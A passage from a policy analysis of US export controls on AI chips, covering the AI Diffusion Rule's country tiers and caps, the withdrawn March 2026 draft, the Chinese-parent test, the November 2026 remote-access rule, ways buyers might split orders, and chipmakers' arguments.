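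Every country in the tier had the same cap, whether it was India, with 1.4 billion people, or Brunei, with fewer than half a million. The United States could as much as double a country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

A shared cap gives buyers a reason to reserve more than they need. BIS tried to prevent this by asking for a purchase order with every application and limiting most licenses to one year. It also promised to publish how much of each cap buyers had used, which is more than it discloses about most licensing.

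Chips stopped counting toward a country's cap after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale." This makes sense for a limit on installed computing power, since a broken chip can't be used for training. But it is counterproductive as a measure against smuggling, because a country whose chips disappeared would have been allowed to import more.

### Validated end users

Large data center operators could get around the caps by becoming validated end users. BIS examines and approves a validated end user once, after which suppliers can ship to it without a separate license for each order. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two kinds.

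Companies from the top tier could become *universal* validated end users. One approval let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, provided they told BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. BIS limited where they could put their chips:

- no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it
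- for US companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

BIS counted these shares across the whole corporate group, including parents and subsidiaries. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been in middle-tier countries, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

*National* validated end users could come from any country outside the bottom tier, so a Malaysian operator could apply. Each approved company's cap in each country started at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. These chips didn't count toward the national cap, and a country could have several approved companies. By 2027, one approved operator in Johor could have owned more than six times as many chips as the national cap allowed for all of Malaysia's licensed buyers combined.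 The national cap therefore did more to encourage Malaysia's larger operators to seek approval than to limit how many chips the country could have.

Applicants had to disclose their dealings with government and military bodies in the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. They also had to certify that they would follow security guidelines, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe as stringent and as requiring extensive reporting. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet three of the guidelines, which it also applied to the storage of the most advanced AI models abroad. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval, so an approved owner couldn't hand its chips to an operator BIS hadn't examined.

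### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and US partners had protested in the months before.

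The government's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not repeal it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement in a formal decision. The law firm Pillsbury concluded afterward that the rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. For the year and a half between the announcement and the rescission, an exporter selling 5,000 chips to India was probably breaking the rule.

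### The March 2026 draft

The Commerce Department's next attempt based licensing mainly on the size of the order, with little regard to the destination country. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, including those to allies. The department never published the text, so public knowledge of it comes from reporters who saw it or spoke to people who had. The fullest summary is TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which combines the accounts of Reuters and Bloomberg.

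Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's latest chip, would have gone through a fairly simple review, and some could have been exempt. An exemption would have required the chipmaker to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that stops the chips from being linked into a large cluster.

Companies building anything bigger would have needed clearance from the US government before applying for a license. Capital Brief, a news site, says they might also have had to disclose their business models or let US officials visit. Reuters described this middle range somewhat differently. It reported that companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and that inspections would have applied at around 200,000 chips.

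The draft would have required the host government to take part if one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. The United States would have approved such projects only for allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI. The draft did not specify how much investment would count as matching. Few projects were that large. For comparison, TrendForce cited the British company Nscale's plan to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips across four sites in the United States and Europe.

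The investment condition had little to do with diversion. A country could track every chip and still fail the condition because it had no money to invest in U.S. data centers. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned against using licenses as leverage in this way, because the departments involved lack the staff for dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. The previous administration needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

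Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, judged the draft considerably stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule. That was true for buyers in Japan or France, since the older rule would have required little more than a certificate. It is less clear for Malaysia. No one reported a national cap in the draft, so a Malaysian company could in principle have won approval for 100,000 chips without becoming a validated end user. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the draft's middle range to validated end-user status. They also objected that even the light review for small orders would bring scattered, low-end demand worldwide into a US regulatory network. Their point about small orders is reasonable, whatever their view of US policy.

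### Why the department withdrew it

The draft went to other agencies in late February, and the White House office that reviews regulations listed it on February 26 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". The press reported on the draft on March 5, and the department withdrew it on March 13. Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) reports that the withdrawal notice gave no reason. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes an administration official who said the discussions had been preliminary, but it quotes no explanation for the withdrawal.

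A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration about AI dominance and national security. That is plausible, but the official had left and was guessing. The department had also put itself in an awkward position. It said on March 5 that it would not return to the previous administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who had read the new draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too.

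### The thresholds compared

These limits are hard to compare because officials set some in TPP and others in numbers of chips. The table converts them using 15,800 TPP for an H100 and 40,000 for Nvidia's GB200, a slightly faster relative of the B200. The second figure follows from Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lists the GB200 at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second (2,500 × 16 = 40,000). The March 2026 draft counted in GB300s, which are newer, so treating them as GB200s gives a minimum TPP.

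| Threshold | Counted for | Million TPP | H100s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Diffusion Rule** | | | | |
| Supplier notifies BIS | Shipments under the allowance | 3.2 | 200 | 80 |
| No license needed, middle tier | Buyer, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 670 |
| Buyer's certificate goes to BIS, top tier | Buyer, cumulative | 253 | 16,000 | 6,300 |
| National cap | Country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
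| National cap with full increase | Country, 2025–2027 | 1,580 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | Company, per country | 633 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | Company, per country | 5,064 | 320,000 | 127,000 |
| **March 2026 draft** | | | | |
| Simple review up to | Shipment | 40 or more | 2,500 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Government assurances, up to | Company | 4,000 or more | 250,000 or more | 100,000 or more |
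| Host government takes part above | Company, per country | 8,000 or more | 500,000 or more | 200,000 or more |
| **November 2026 rule** | | | | |
| Computing power for Chinese companies | Data center, or linked data centers | 12 | 760 | 300 |
| **Proposal** | | | | |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, no license needed | Buyer, per year | 4.7 | 300 | 120 |

The 12 million TPP threshold for renting to Chinese companies serves a different purpose from the others, but it is still low. BIS now requires a license at less than half the computing power it would have let an ordinary Malaysian buyer import each year without one.

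The national cap looks small when counted in modern chips. Anthropic's table lists the GB200's power draw as 1,200 watts, so 20,000 of them use about 24 megawatts before cooling, as much as one mid-sized data center. All the licensed buyers in a country would share that capacity over three years.

Counting in chips has the opposite problem from counting in TPP, because a 1,000-chip limit allows more computing power with each generation unless the rule converts newer chips into GB300 equivalents. The reports don't mention whether the draft did. Conversion also matters for older chips. The Johor operator's 2,000 H100s have less computing power than 1,000 GB300s, but would exceed a 1,000-chip limit without conversion.

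### Splitting an order

How easily a buyer can split an order to stay under a threshold depends on which purchases count toward the same total. Suppose the Johor operator wants 5,100 H100s and the limit is 1,700.

If the limit applies to each shipment, the operator can stay under it by ordering three deliveries of 1,700, without lying or hiring lawyers. A shipment limit on its own therefore does little to stop a buyer who knows the rule.

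If the limit applies to each buyer per year, as in the AI Diffusion Rule, three deliveries in one year exceed it. The operator can spread them over three calendar years in 13 months, with one delivery in December, one the next month, and one the January after that. Or it can set up two more companies to take the other deliveries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that a company could accumulate large numbers of chips through several shell organizations. Each shell could truthfully certify that it had bought no other chips, because BIS defined the buyer as the entity that owns the chips. The shells couldn't later transfer the chips to one company under the allowance, but they could keep them in the same building. About 30 shells buying 1,700 H100s each would have matched Malaysia's national cap in a year.

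A limit per corporate group would count the three companies as one. BIS used such a limit for the universal validated end users' location shares, but may have avoided one for small buyers because their suppliers would have had to trace every shareholder. A group limit would force the smuggler to hide the common owner by using nominee directors or putting a friend's name on the register. That is harder than registering another company, and it involves people who could expose the scheme. But a group limit would also make the size rule depend on the seller knowing who owns the buyer, a weakness that a country-based license was supposed to avoid.

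The other rules leave gaps too. The March 2026 draft applied its top threshold separately to each company in each country, so a company could have put 199,000 chips in Malaysia and another 199,000 in Thailand without reaching it. The November 2026 rule counts chips per data center, but treats data centers networked to share work and data as one. A Chinese customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would work well for running copies of a finished model but poorly for training one large model.

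The draft's software condition was the most interesting answer to the splitting of large orders. If the software keeps small lots of chips from being linked into a large cluster, buyers gain less by collecting them. The condition would work only if buyers couldn't remove the software, and they have plenty of time to try once they have the machines.

Records also help. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have received 30 certificates from 30 new Malaysian companies, each for an amount just under the limit. An analyst might have noticed the pattern, but only after the chips had been delivered.

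### Repairing the tiers

Defenders of tiers agree that the allowance was too large. Anthropic, which supported the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted BIS to keep it in force while revising it, valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and called orders of that size a smuggling risk. It did not propose a limit but suggested that an existing committee of four government agencies set one. Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with Chinese developers and needs chips itself, but that doesn't change the size of the gap.

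Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a limit of about 300 H100s per company per year. At Anthropic's price that is roughly $7 million, and a smuggler would need 167 shell companies instead of 30 to collect 50,000 chips in a year. They would then double the limit every year for three years to keep up with faster chips. That seems too generous, because three doublings bring it to 2,400 H100s, which is above the allowance they criticize.

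Their other changes would loosen the rule by adding Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union to the top tier, raising India's cap, and dropping the 7 percent limit on what a trusted cloud company can put in one country. They think that limit added little security beyond the 25 percent limit and the security requirements.

Anthropic asked more of countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, its government would have to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

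### Second-class partners

India and Israel complained about being left out of the top tier. The rule also put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, although goods move freely between them. To the governments of countries like Poland and Singapore, the list looked like a ranking of Washington's friends. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn of serious diplomatic harm if partners believe that Washington is shutting them out of AI.

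They reply that the middle tier was less restrictive than it sounded, because most purchases could go ahead, most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, and governments could negotiate for more. They would also tell governments openly that a country can move to a higher tier, which the AI Diffusion Rule did not mention.

This is a decent answer to a Malaysian bank that wants a few hundred chips, but a weaker one to a government that wants its own leading AI company. BIS set the caps for national validated end users about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis describe the rule as an effort to keep much AI data center construction in the United States and send most purchases through a few American cloud companies. Because the rule was designed to keep the middle tier behind, better customs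 checks at Malaysia's Port Klang would not have closed the gap.

The March 2026 draft avoided ranking countries, mostly by requiring Japan to seek permission too. A way for countries to move up a tier would be better for everyone, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advise against specifying exactly which reforms would qualify, because the United States would lose bargaining power. However, a government deciding whether to fund a hundred more inspectors would probably want to know what it would get in return. Anthropic's three conditions come closer to something a government could act on, though the last would require it to police its companies' dealings with China well beyond AI chips.

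## Licensing by owner and user: Chinese parents and rented computing power

Grading countries draws the United States into arguments with friendly governments about their customs services, although its main worry is what Chinese companies do with the chips. The alternative is to base license requirements on who owns the buyer and who uses the chips, so that a data center in Johor would face the same rules as one in Frankfurt. The United States has applied this approach since 2023 to Chinese companies that buy chips abroad, with a year of confusion in the middle, and since November 2026 to those that rent them.

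### The parent test

The 2023 rule required a license to supply AI chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, regardless of where the chips would be delivered. D:5 includes China, Russia and Iran, but China is the only D:5 country with large chip buyers outside its borders. BIS added the requirement, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), because of credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. The 2022 controls had applied to chips shipped to China and Macau, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could order chips like any other Malaysian company. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the 2023 rule's aim as keeping the companies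 it covers from training AI models on servers they set up in other countries.

The test depends only on where a company and its parent are headquartered, and a company falls under it if either headquarters is in China. It covers the Malaysian subsidiary of a Hangzhou company because of the parent, and a Hangzhou company owned by a Singaporean holding company because of its own headquarters. It doesn't cover a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent, even if a Chinese investor holds a large minority stake. On its face, it also doesn't cover a company whose founders have moved both its headquarters and its top holding company from Beijing to Singapore. The test doesn't address the separate question of how much Chinese ownership or control ought to matter.

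The test still leaves unclear whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which matters for a data center that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own in equal shares. Exporters raised the question in 2023. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that BIS's 2026 guidance on the test left the question open, and even used the plural, "ultimate parent companies", in one sentence.

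### How the test fell into doubt

BIS first put the parent test in section 744.23 of the regulations, among the controls on particular users and uses. In the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the test for the most powerful chips to section 742.6, alongside the new worldwide license requirement, but left the test for a weaker class of chips in section 744.23.

Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but left unclear whether that included the test it had moved. An exporter could conclude that BIS would no longer object to unlicensed sales of Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, even though sales of weaker chips to the same subsidiary still required a license. It is hard to believe that anyone at BIS wanted this result, but the question was a real one for exporters, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license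 requirement for exports* (2026) explains.

It isn't clear how many sellers acted on the generous reading. Nvidia said it had already received a letter from the Commerce Department about the license requirement (Tolomia 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). But server makers and distributors also sell Nvidia's chips, and they may not have known about the letter. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said on social media that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", Reuters reported. That was an inference, and estimates of how many chips they bought are rough. An undated, anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" also circulated in Washington before BIS acted.

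### What BIS restored in May 2026, and what it left alone

BIS said on May 31, 2026, in its roughly one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that it was still enforcing the parent test for the most powerful chips. It reasoned that the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered the test.

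Law firms disagreed about which version of the test had survived. The 2023 version applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were for a Chinese company. Hogan Lovells note that the version in section 742.6 has no such condition. It imposes strict liability, so a server maker that is deceived by a forged company record has still broken the law. Baker McKenzie say the May 2025 announcement effectively returned exporters to the 2023 version. BIS cited section 742.6 in the guidance, which favors Hogan Lovells' reading.

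BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centers that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips they already had. Without this assurance, they might have had to worry about General Prohibition Ten, which bars dealing in goods known to have been exported illegally. The rule covers use and servicing as well as resale, so even a technician who replaced a fan could have been at risk.

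Holland & Knight (2026) observe that BIS neither defined a bona fide operator nor set a timeline. The term might cover only a Malaysian company that unknowingly bought restricted chips, or also the Chinese subsidiary that ordered them. The assurance does not extend to the companies that sold the chips. BIS instead directed readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, under which a company reports its own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty.

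*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls, urges the department to start revoking Chinese companies' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully, and urges Congress to investigate. FDD reads the assurance to operators as a sign that American companies had made illegal sales. The assurance is weak evidence of that, because BIS might have given it to calm data center owners who weren't sure what they had bought. FDD's complaint that BIS had added no due diligence duties was easier to verify, and BIS added some in November.

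### Why renting was outside the controls

A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips for a data center abroad could still rent someone else's. The legal basis for this was a letter from BIS to a company that had asked in October 2008 whether the export regulations covered selling computing power over the internet, then a fairly new business. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

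BIS added that the provider was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed, and did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. But a provider that sent the customer controlled software or technical instructions was exporting those. An American provider also needed a license if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extends the reasoning to programs that run on a US server. The foreign user sends in data and gets results back, but the program stays on the server, so nobody has exported it.

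This made sense when the main concern was where machines and software went. It made less sense from 2022, when BIS began to restrict chips because of the AI models people could train on them. A laboratory in Hangzhou can train much the same model on chips in Johor as on chips in Hangzhou. BIS knew about the problem by 2023, when it asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules, including one requiring them to identify their customers, but it did not restrict renting at the time.

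Doubt about BIS's legal powers may have been one reason for hesitation. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority over cloud computing. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network.

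BIS acted without waiting for the bill to become law. The November rule regulates the chips rather than the service. It requires a license to ship them to a data center that will rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

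A data center in Virginia that buys its servers from an American supplier isn't exporting anything, and BIS describes the control as applying to overseas data centers. So the Hangzhou laboratory could apparently rent chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license under this rule. The House bill would let BIS regulate such rentals too.

### The remote-access control, step by step

The new control, section 744.24 of the regulations, applies to AI chips and machines containing them that are going to any foreign country. The seller needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips are going to a data center that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge here too, so a seller can't ignore an operator's announcement that it has signed a large Chinese customer. BIS uses the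 parent test to decide which customers count as Chinese.

The control also covers indirect access, such as when an operator rents servers to a reseller in Singapore that then rents them to a laboratory in Hangzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will review license applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, which presumes denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. BIS doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that an operator can cut off a customer that breaks the conditions of a license, while a chip the customer owns is much harder to take back.

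The threshold measures computing speed, regardless of how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 750 for a year stays under it despite getting almost 70 times as much computing done. A threshold in chip-hours would more closely reflect what it takes to train a model, but operators would have to keep a running total, and a seller could hardly predict that total in advance.

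Computing power in different buildings can count toward the same total if the buildings are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. An operator therefore can't put 700 H100s in each of five neighboring buildings, connect them, and count each building separately.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data center buys chips to serve local banks and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, that change of use counts as a transfer, and whoever makes it needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. This includes an operator that bought its servers secondhand and had no part in the original export.

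Morrison Foerster adds that exporters can't rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of US content. A company therefore can't avoid the control by building controlled American chips into a much larger foreign machine.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show, because in its view they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a Chinese shopping site that serves customers in Southeast Asia. But Alibaba and ByteDance, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems, also develop advanced AI models and can use the same chips for both.

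Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by that date isn't enough. Because the agencies can take more than 90 days to decide on an application, an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

A data center that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this wording because an operator that carries on as before isn't exporting or transferring anything, so BIS would find it hard to accuse the operator of doing so without a license. BIS can still make it difficult for the operator to buy more chips, which is a serious threat because data center customers want the latest ones.

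### A data center in Johor with mixed customers

Suppose the Johor operator has 250 servers with eight H100s each, about 32 million TPP in all, and rents them to four customers.

| Customer | Ultimate parent in | Servers | Million TPP | Counts toward the 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Malaysia | 80 | 10.1 | No |
| Game studio | Japan | 70 | 8.8 | No |
| Online shop | China | 60 | 7.6 | Not if it only runs a recommender system |
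| AI laboratory, through a reseller in Singapore | China | 40 | 5.1 | Yes |

The two Chinese customers together have 100 servers, or 12.6 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The rule's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would add its Chinese customers together. If the shop uses its servers only to recommend products, only the laboratory's 5.1 million TPP should count, and the operator doesn't need a license under this control. To be sure, the operator has to know who is behind the reseller and what the shop is running.

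If the game studio left and the laboratory wanted its 70 servers, the laboratory would have 110 servers, or 13.9 million TPP, and the operator would need a license before handing them over. The operator could avoid applying by letting the laboratory have only 54 of the 70, which would keep the laboratory's total just under the threshold, at 11.9 million TPP.

If the data center goes over the threshold, new servers for the bank would seem to need a license too. The control applies to chips going to a data center that supplies too much computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS's description makes no exception for chips that will serve other customers. In Malaysia the bank's servers need a license anyway because of the country, but a bank in Frankfurt could also need one if it shared a data center with a large Chinese customer.

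The laboratory might instead keep its 40 servers in Johor and rent 60 more at the operator's second site, in Bangkok. Each site is below the threshold on its own, but if the operator has linked them, the total is 12.6 million. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping Chinese customers' computing power separate. This could protect an operator's other customers from the license requirement, but some servers would sit idle when one group is busy and the other isn't.

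### Why follow the company instead of the country

The best argument for controls based on owners and users is that they match the reason for having controls. The US government isn't worried about a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, which could buy servers without a US license if these were the only controls. A subsidiary of a Hangzhou company couldn't escape them by moving from Malaysia to the Philippines, because its parent would still be Chinese.

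These controls can also deal with cases that a country list handles badly, such as the Chinese engineers who carried their data to Malaysia. The remote-access control could apply to an arrangement like theirs if it was large enough, because the control depends on which company gets the computing power, whether its staff log in from Hangzhou or sit next to the machines.

This approach also helps diplomatically, because the same test applies in Germany and Malaysia and nobody has to rank governments. China would still object, but Malaysia's government would have less reason to feel that the United States had singled it out.

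The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a narrower argument for including rentals, which is that companies shouldn't be able to get around the controls on shipments by using data centers in third countries. That seems right. If a Chinese company can legally rent 10,000 chips in Johor, stopping it from buying them there achieves much less. (It also has less reason to smuggle, so restricting rentals might push some companies back toward smuggled chips.)

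BIS evidently didn't think tests of owners and users were enough, because it introduced the five-country list in the same rule. The most likely reason is that these tests depend on facts that a Chinese company can hide.

### Hidden owners and hidden users

It is easier to hide who rents a data center's computing power than who owns the data center. Hiding the owner requires someone to register a company, find directors who will pass a background check, and lease a building, all of which leaves records. But a Singaporean company with a bank account and a local director can sign a cloud computing contract and pass the login details to a laboratory in China. Strict liability gives a chip seller a good reason to investigate its buyers more carefully, but it doesn't give the seller access to a shell company's real financial records.

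In May, McGuire warned that Chinese shell companies might also order advanced chips of their own design from factories such as TSMC's. Tolomia reports that he said the factories no longer had a duty to check for this with special care, and that the guidance had not fixed this. The November rule's tighter presumptions for chip factories address at least part of the problem.

The control on rentals depends heavily on data center operators. In 2009, BIS told cloud providers that they didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. It now expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This goes further than the parent test. A Malaysian customer in which a Chinese investor holds 15 percent doesn't count toward the threshold, but the operator is still supposed to find out about the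 investor. BIS presumably wants operators to notice signs of a front company, but this is a lot to ask of a small operator whose customers have shareholders in several countries.

The recommender exemption is even harder to police, because it depends on what the customer does with the machines. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud provider couldn't see which application a customer was running. Providers may have better tools now, but many customers choose a provider partly because it promises not to look at their data. An operator could ask customers to certify that they run only recommender systems, but a customer that wanted to train a language model would presumably sign a false certification.

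### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The November rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that Chinese companies had already used remotely. If those arrangements were legal, an operator that rented 5,000 chips to a Chinese company in 2025 faces only the new deadline. If they were illegal, the company that supplied the chips could face penalties, and General Prohibition Ten could also apply to anyone who keeps the machines running.

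The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a strong defense. On Wiley's reading, US export controls before November 2026 did not stop data centers from giving remote access to places where exporting the chips would have required a license. BIS also described the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which helps operators because there would have been less to extend if the existing controls had already covered rentals.

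BIS could still argue that the parent test, which covers chips "for" a Chinese company, includes chips that an operator owns but bought to fill that company's order. BIS also warned in 2009 that its answer might not hold if the facts were different. The company that asked had described customers sharing a pool of computers, which is quite unlike a building full of AI chips set aside for one tenant. The argument is reasonable for a data center built for a single Chinese customer, but much weaker for a cloud company with hundreds of customers, a few of them Chinese.

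The uncertainty makes the February deadline harder for operators to handle. To get a license, an operator that has been renting to Chinese companies must tell BIS about those rentals, and BIS may decide that some were violations.

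## Selling to partners without country licenses: the case from chipmakers and export promoters

Under the November rule, many companies in friendly countries have to wait for US permission to get AI chips. Chipmakers and the officials who promote American AI abroad have generally preferred to let partners buy freely and to pursue missing chips and the people who move them. Nobody has set out this position in full in one place. The chip industry's trade association has made the commercial argument, US officials have made the diplomatic one, and Nvidia has recently expanded the kinds of checks that might replace licenses.

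### The commercial argument

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for nearly all of the US chip industry's revenue, accepts that export controls are necessary for national security but objects to controls that drive customers away. In comments on BIS's rule for chip factories, SIA (2025) wrote that recent controls were causing many customers around the world to shift to suppliers outside the United States. The industry earns about 70 percent of its revenue overseas and spends about 20 percent of revenue on research, so lost sales abroad would also mean less money for developing the next generation of chips.

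The association worries especially that American chips will be "designed out". A manufacturer that redesigns its product around a foreign chip to avoid US rules has little reason to switch back when the rules change. The association asked the Commerce Department to study whether past controls had achieved their goals and whether other tools might work better. It also wanted the United States to coordinate its controls with other chipmaking countries so foreign competitors would face the same limits.

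The request for a study is reasonable, but the rest of the argument is stronger for ordinary chips than for AI chips. The 70 percent figure covers the whole industry, including chips for cars and phones, which have many suppliers. US law applies to nearly every advanced AI chip wherever it is made, so a Malaysian data center that wants to avoid a US license has few suppliers to choose from other than Chinese chipmakers.

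Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States should keep selling to Chinese companies too, because this deepens their dependence on American technology. Tang and Tran (2026) offer some evidence against this in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They find that allowing H200 sales to China does not appear to have slowed Beijing's effort to replace American chips, and they cite reports that Beijing has made some companies buy a minimum share of Chinese chips before it approves imports. But someone who rejects Huang's argument about China could still think that Malaysian banks should be free to buy American chips.

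### The diplomatic argument

The officials who dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 objected to ranking friendly countries. BIS said the rule would have hurt ties with dozens of governments by giving them "second-tier status", according to FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025). BIS replaced the tiers with advice to companies on preventing diversion. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software, on the view that countries will build on China's technology if they don't build on America's.

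The five-country list is hard to reconcile with the objection to second-tier status, since BIS has now told Singapore and four other countries that they pose an unacceptable risk. BIS would probably reply that the list covers five countries rather than dozens and that it concerns diversion. BIS doesn't seem to think it has changed its position. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS, in announcing the November rule, said it was still committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. So an official can favor both export promotion and country licenses, provided the licenses come quickly.

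FDD, which usually wants tighter controls, also thought the AI Diffusion Rule was too rigid. It proposed that the United States tell customers openly which security measures it expects, such as screening foreign investment and aligning export controls, and let those that comply buy freely. Export promoters want something similar, but without requiring buyers to meet these conditions first.

### Nvidia's response to the November rule

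Nvidia has not fought the rule in public. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (TechSpot, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, then told buyers in those four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Financial Times's sources did not know how long Nvidia would block the shipments.

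On November 30, the company published *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), which says that Nvidia is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide and supports a law to give them a stronger legal basis. This is surprising for a company with so much to lose from the rules. The passage is about cloud services, though, so it would be a stretch to read it as support for the five-country license.

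The part of the statement about supply is closest to the older industry position. Nvidia says it has always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. It leaves it to Congress and the administration to decide which chips "countries of concern" can have, and how many. Nvidia does not say whether it considers Malaysia an allied country or a country of concern.

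Nvidia might endorse rules under pressure that it would otherwise oppose. It sells the chips that export licensing restricts, and in January 2025 it publicly criticized the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for large chip shipments to most countries.

### Checks by the seller

The first substitute for a license is having the seller check the customer. Before a sale, the seller can look into the buyer's owners, ask what the machines are for, and compare the order with the buyer's size. Afterward, it can visit the data center and count the chips. Nvidia says it already makes such visits and will continue to. It is also adding a chief compliance officer and a vice president who, with a team of former government staff, will work with intelligence agencies.

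Friendly countries benefit because their honest buyers don't have to wait for an official in Washington to approve a purchase. A seller may also notice things that BIS wouldn't, such as a customer that never asks for technical support on 2,000 new chips. If the seller learns something new about the customer a year later, it can refuse the next order.

A seller loses money when it refuses a customer. TechSpot reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than in the previous 12 months, although some of that came from Taiwan and China. The threat of penalties counters the temptation to sell anyway, but only for violations the seller expects someone to discover.

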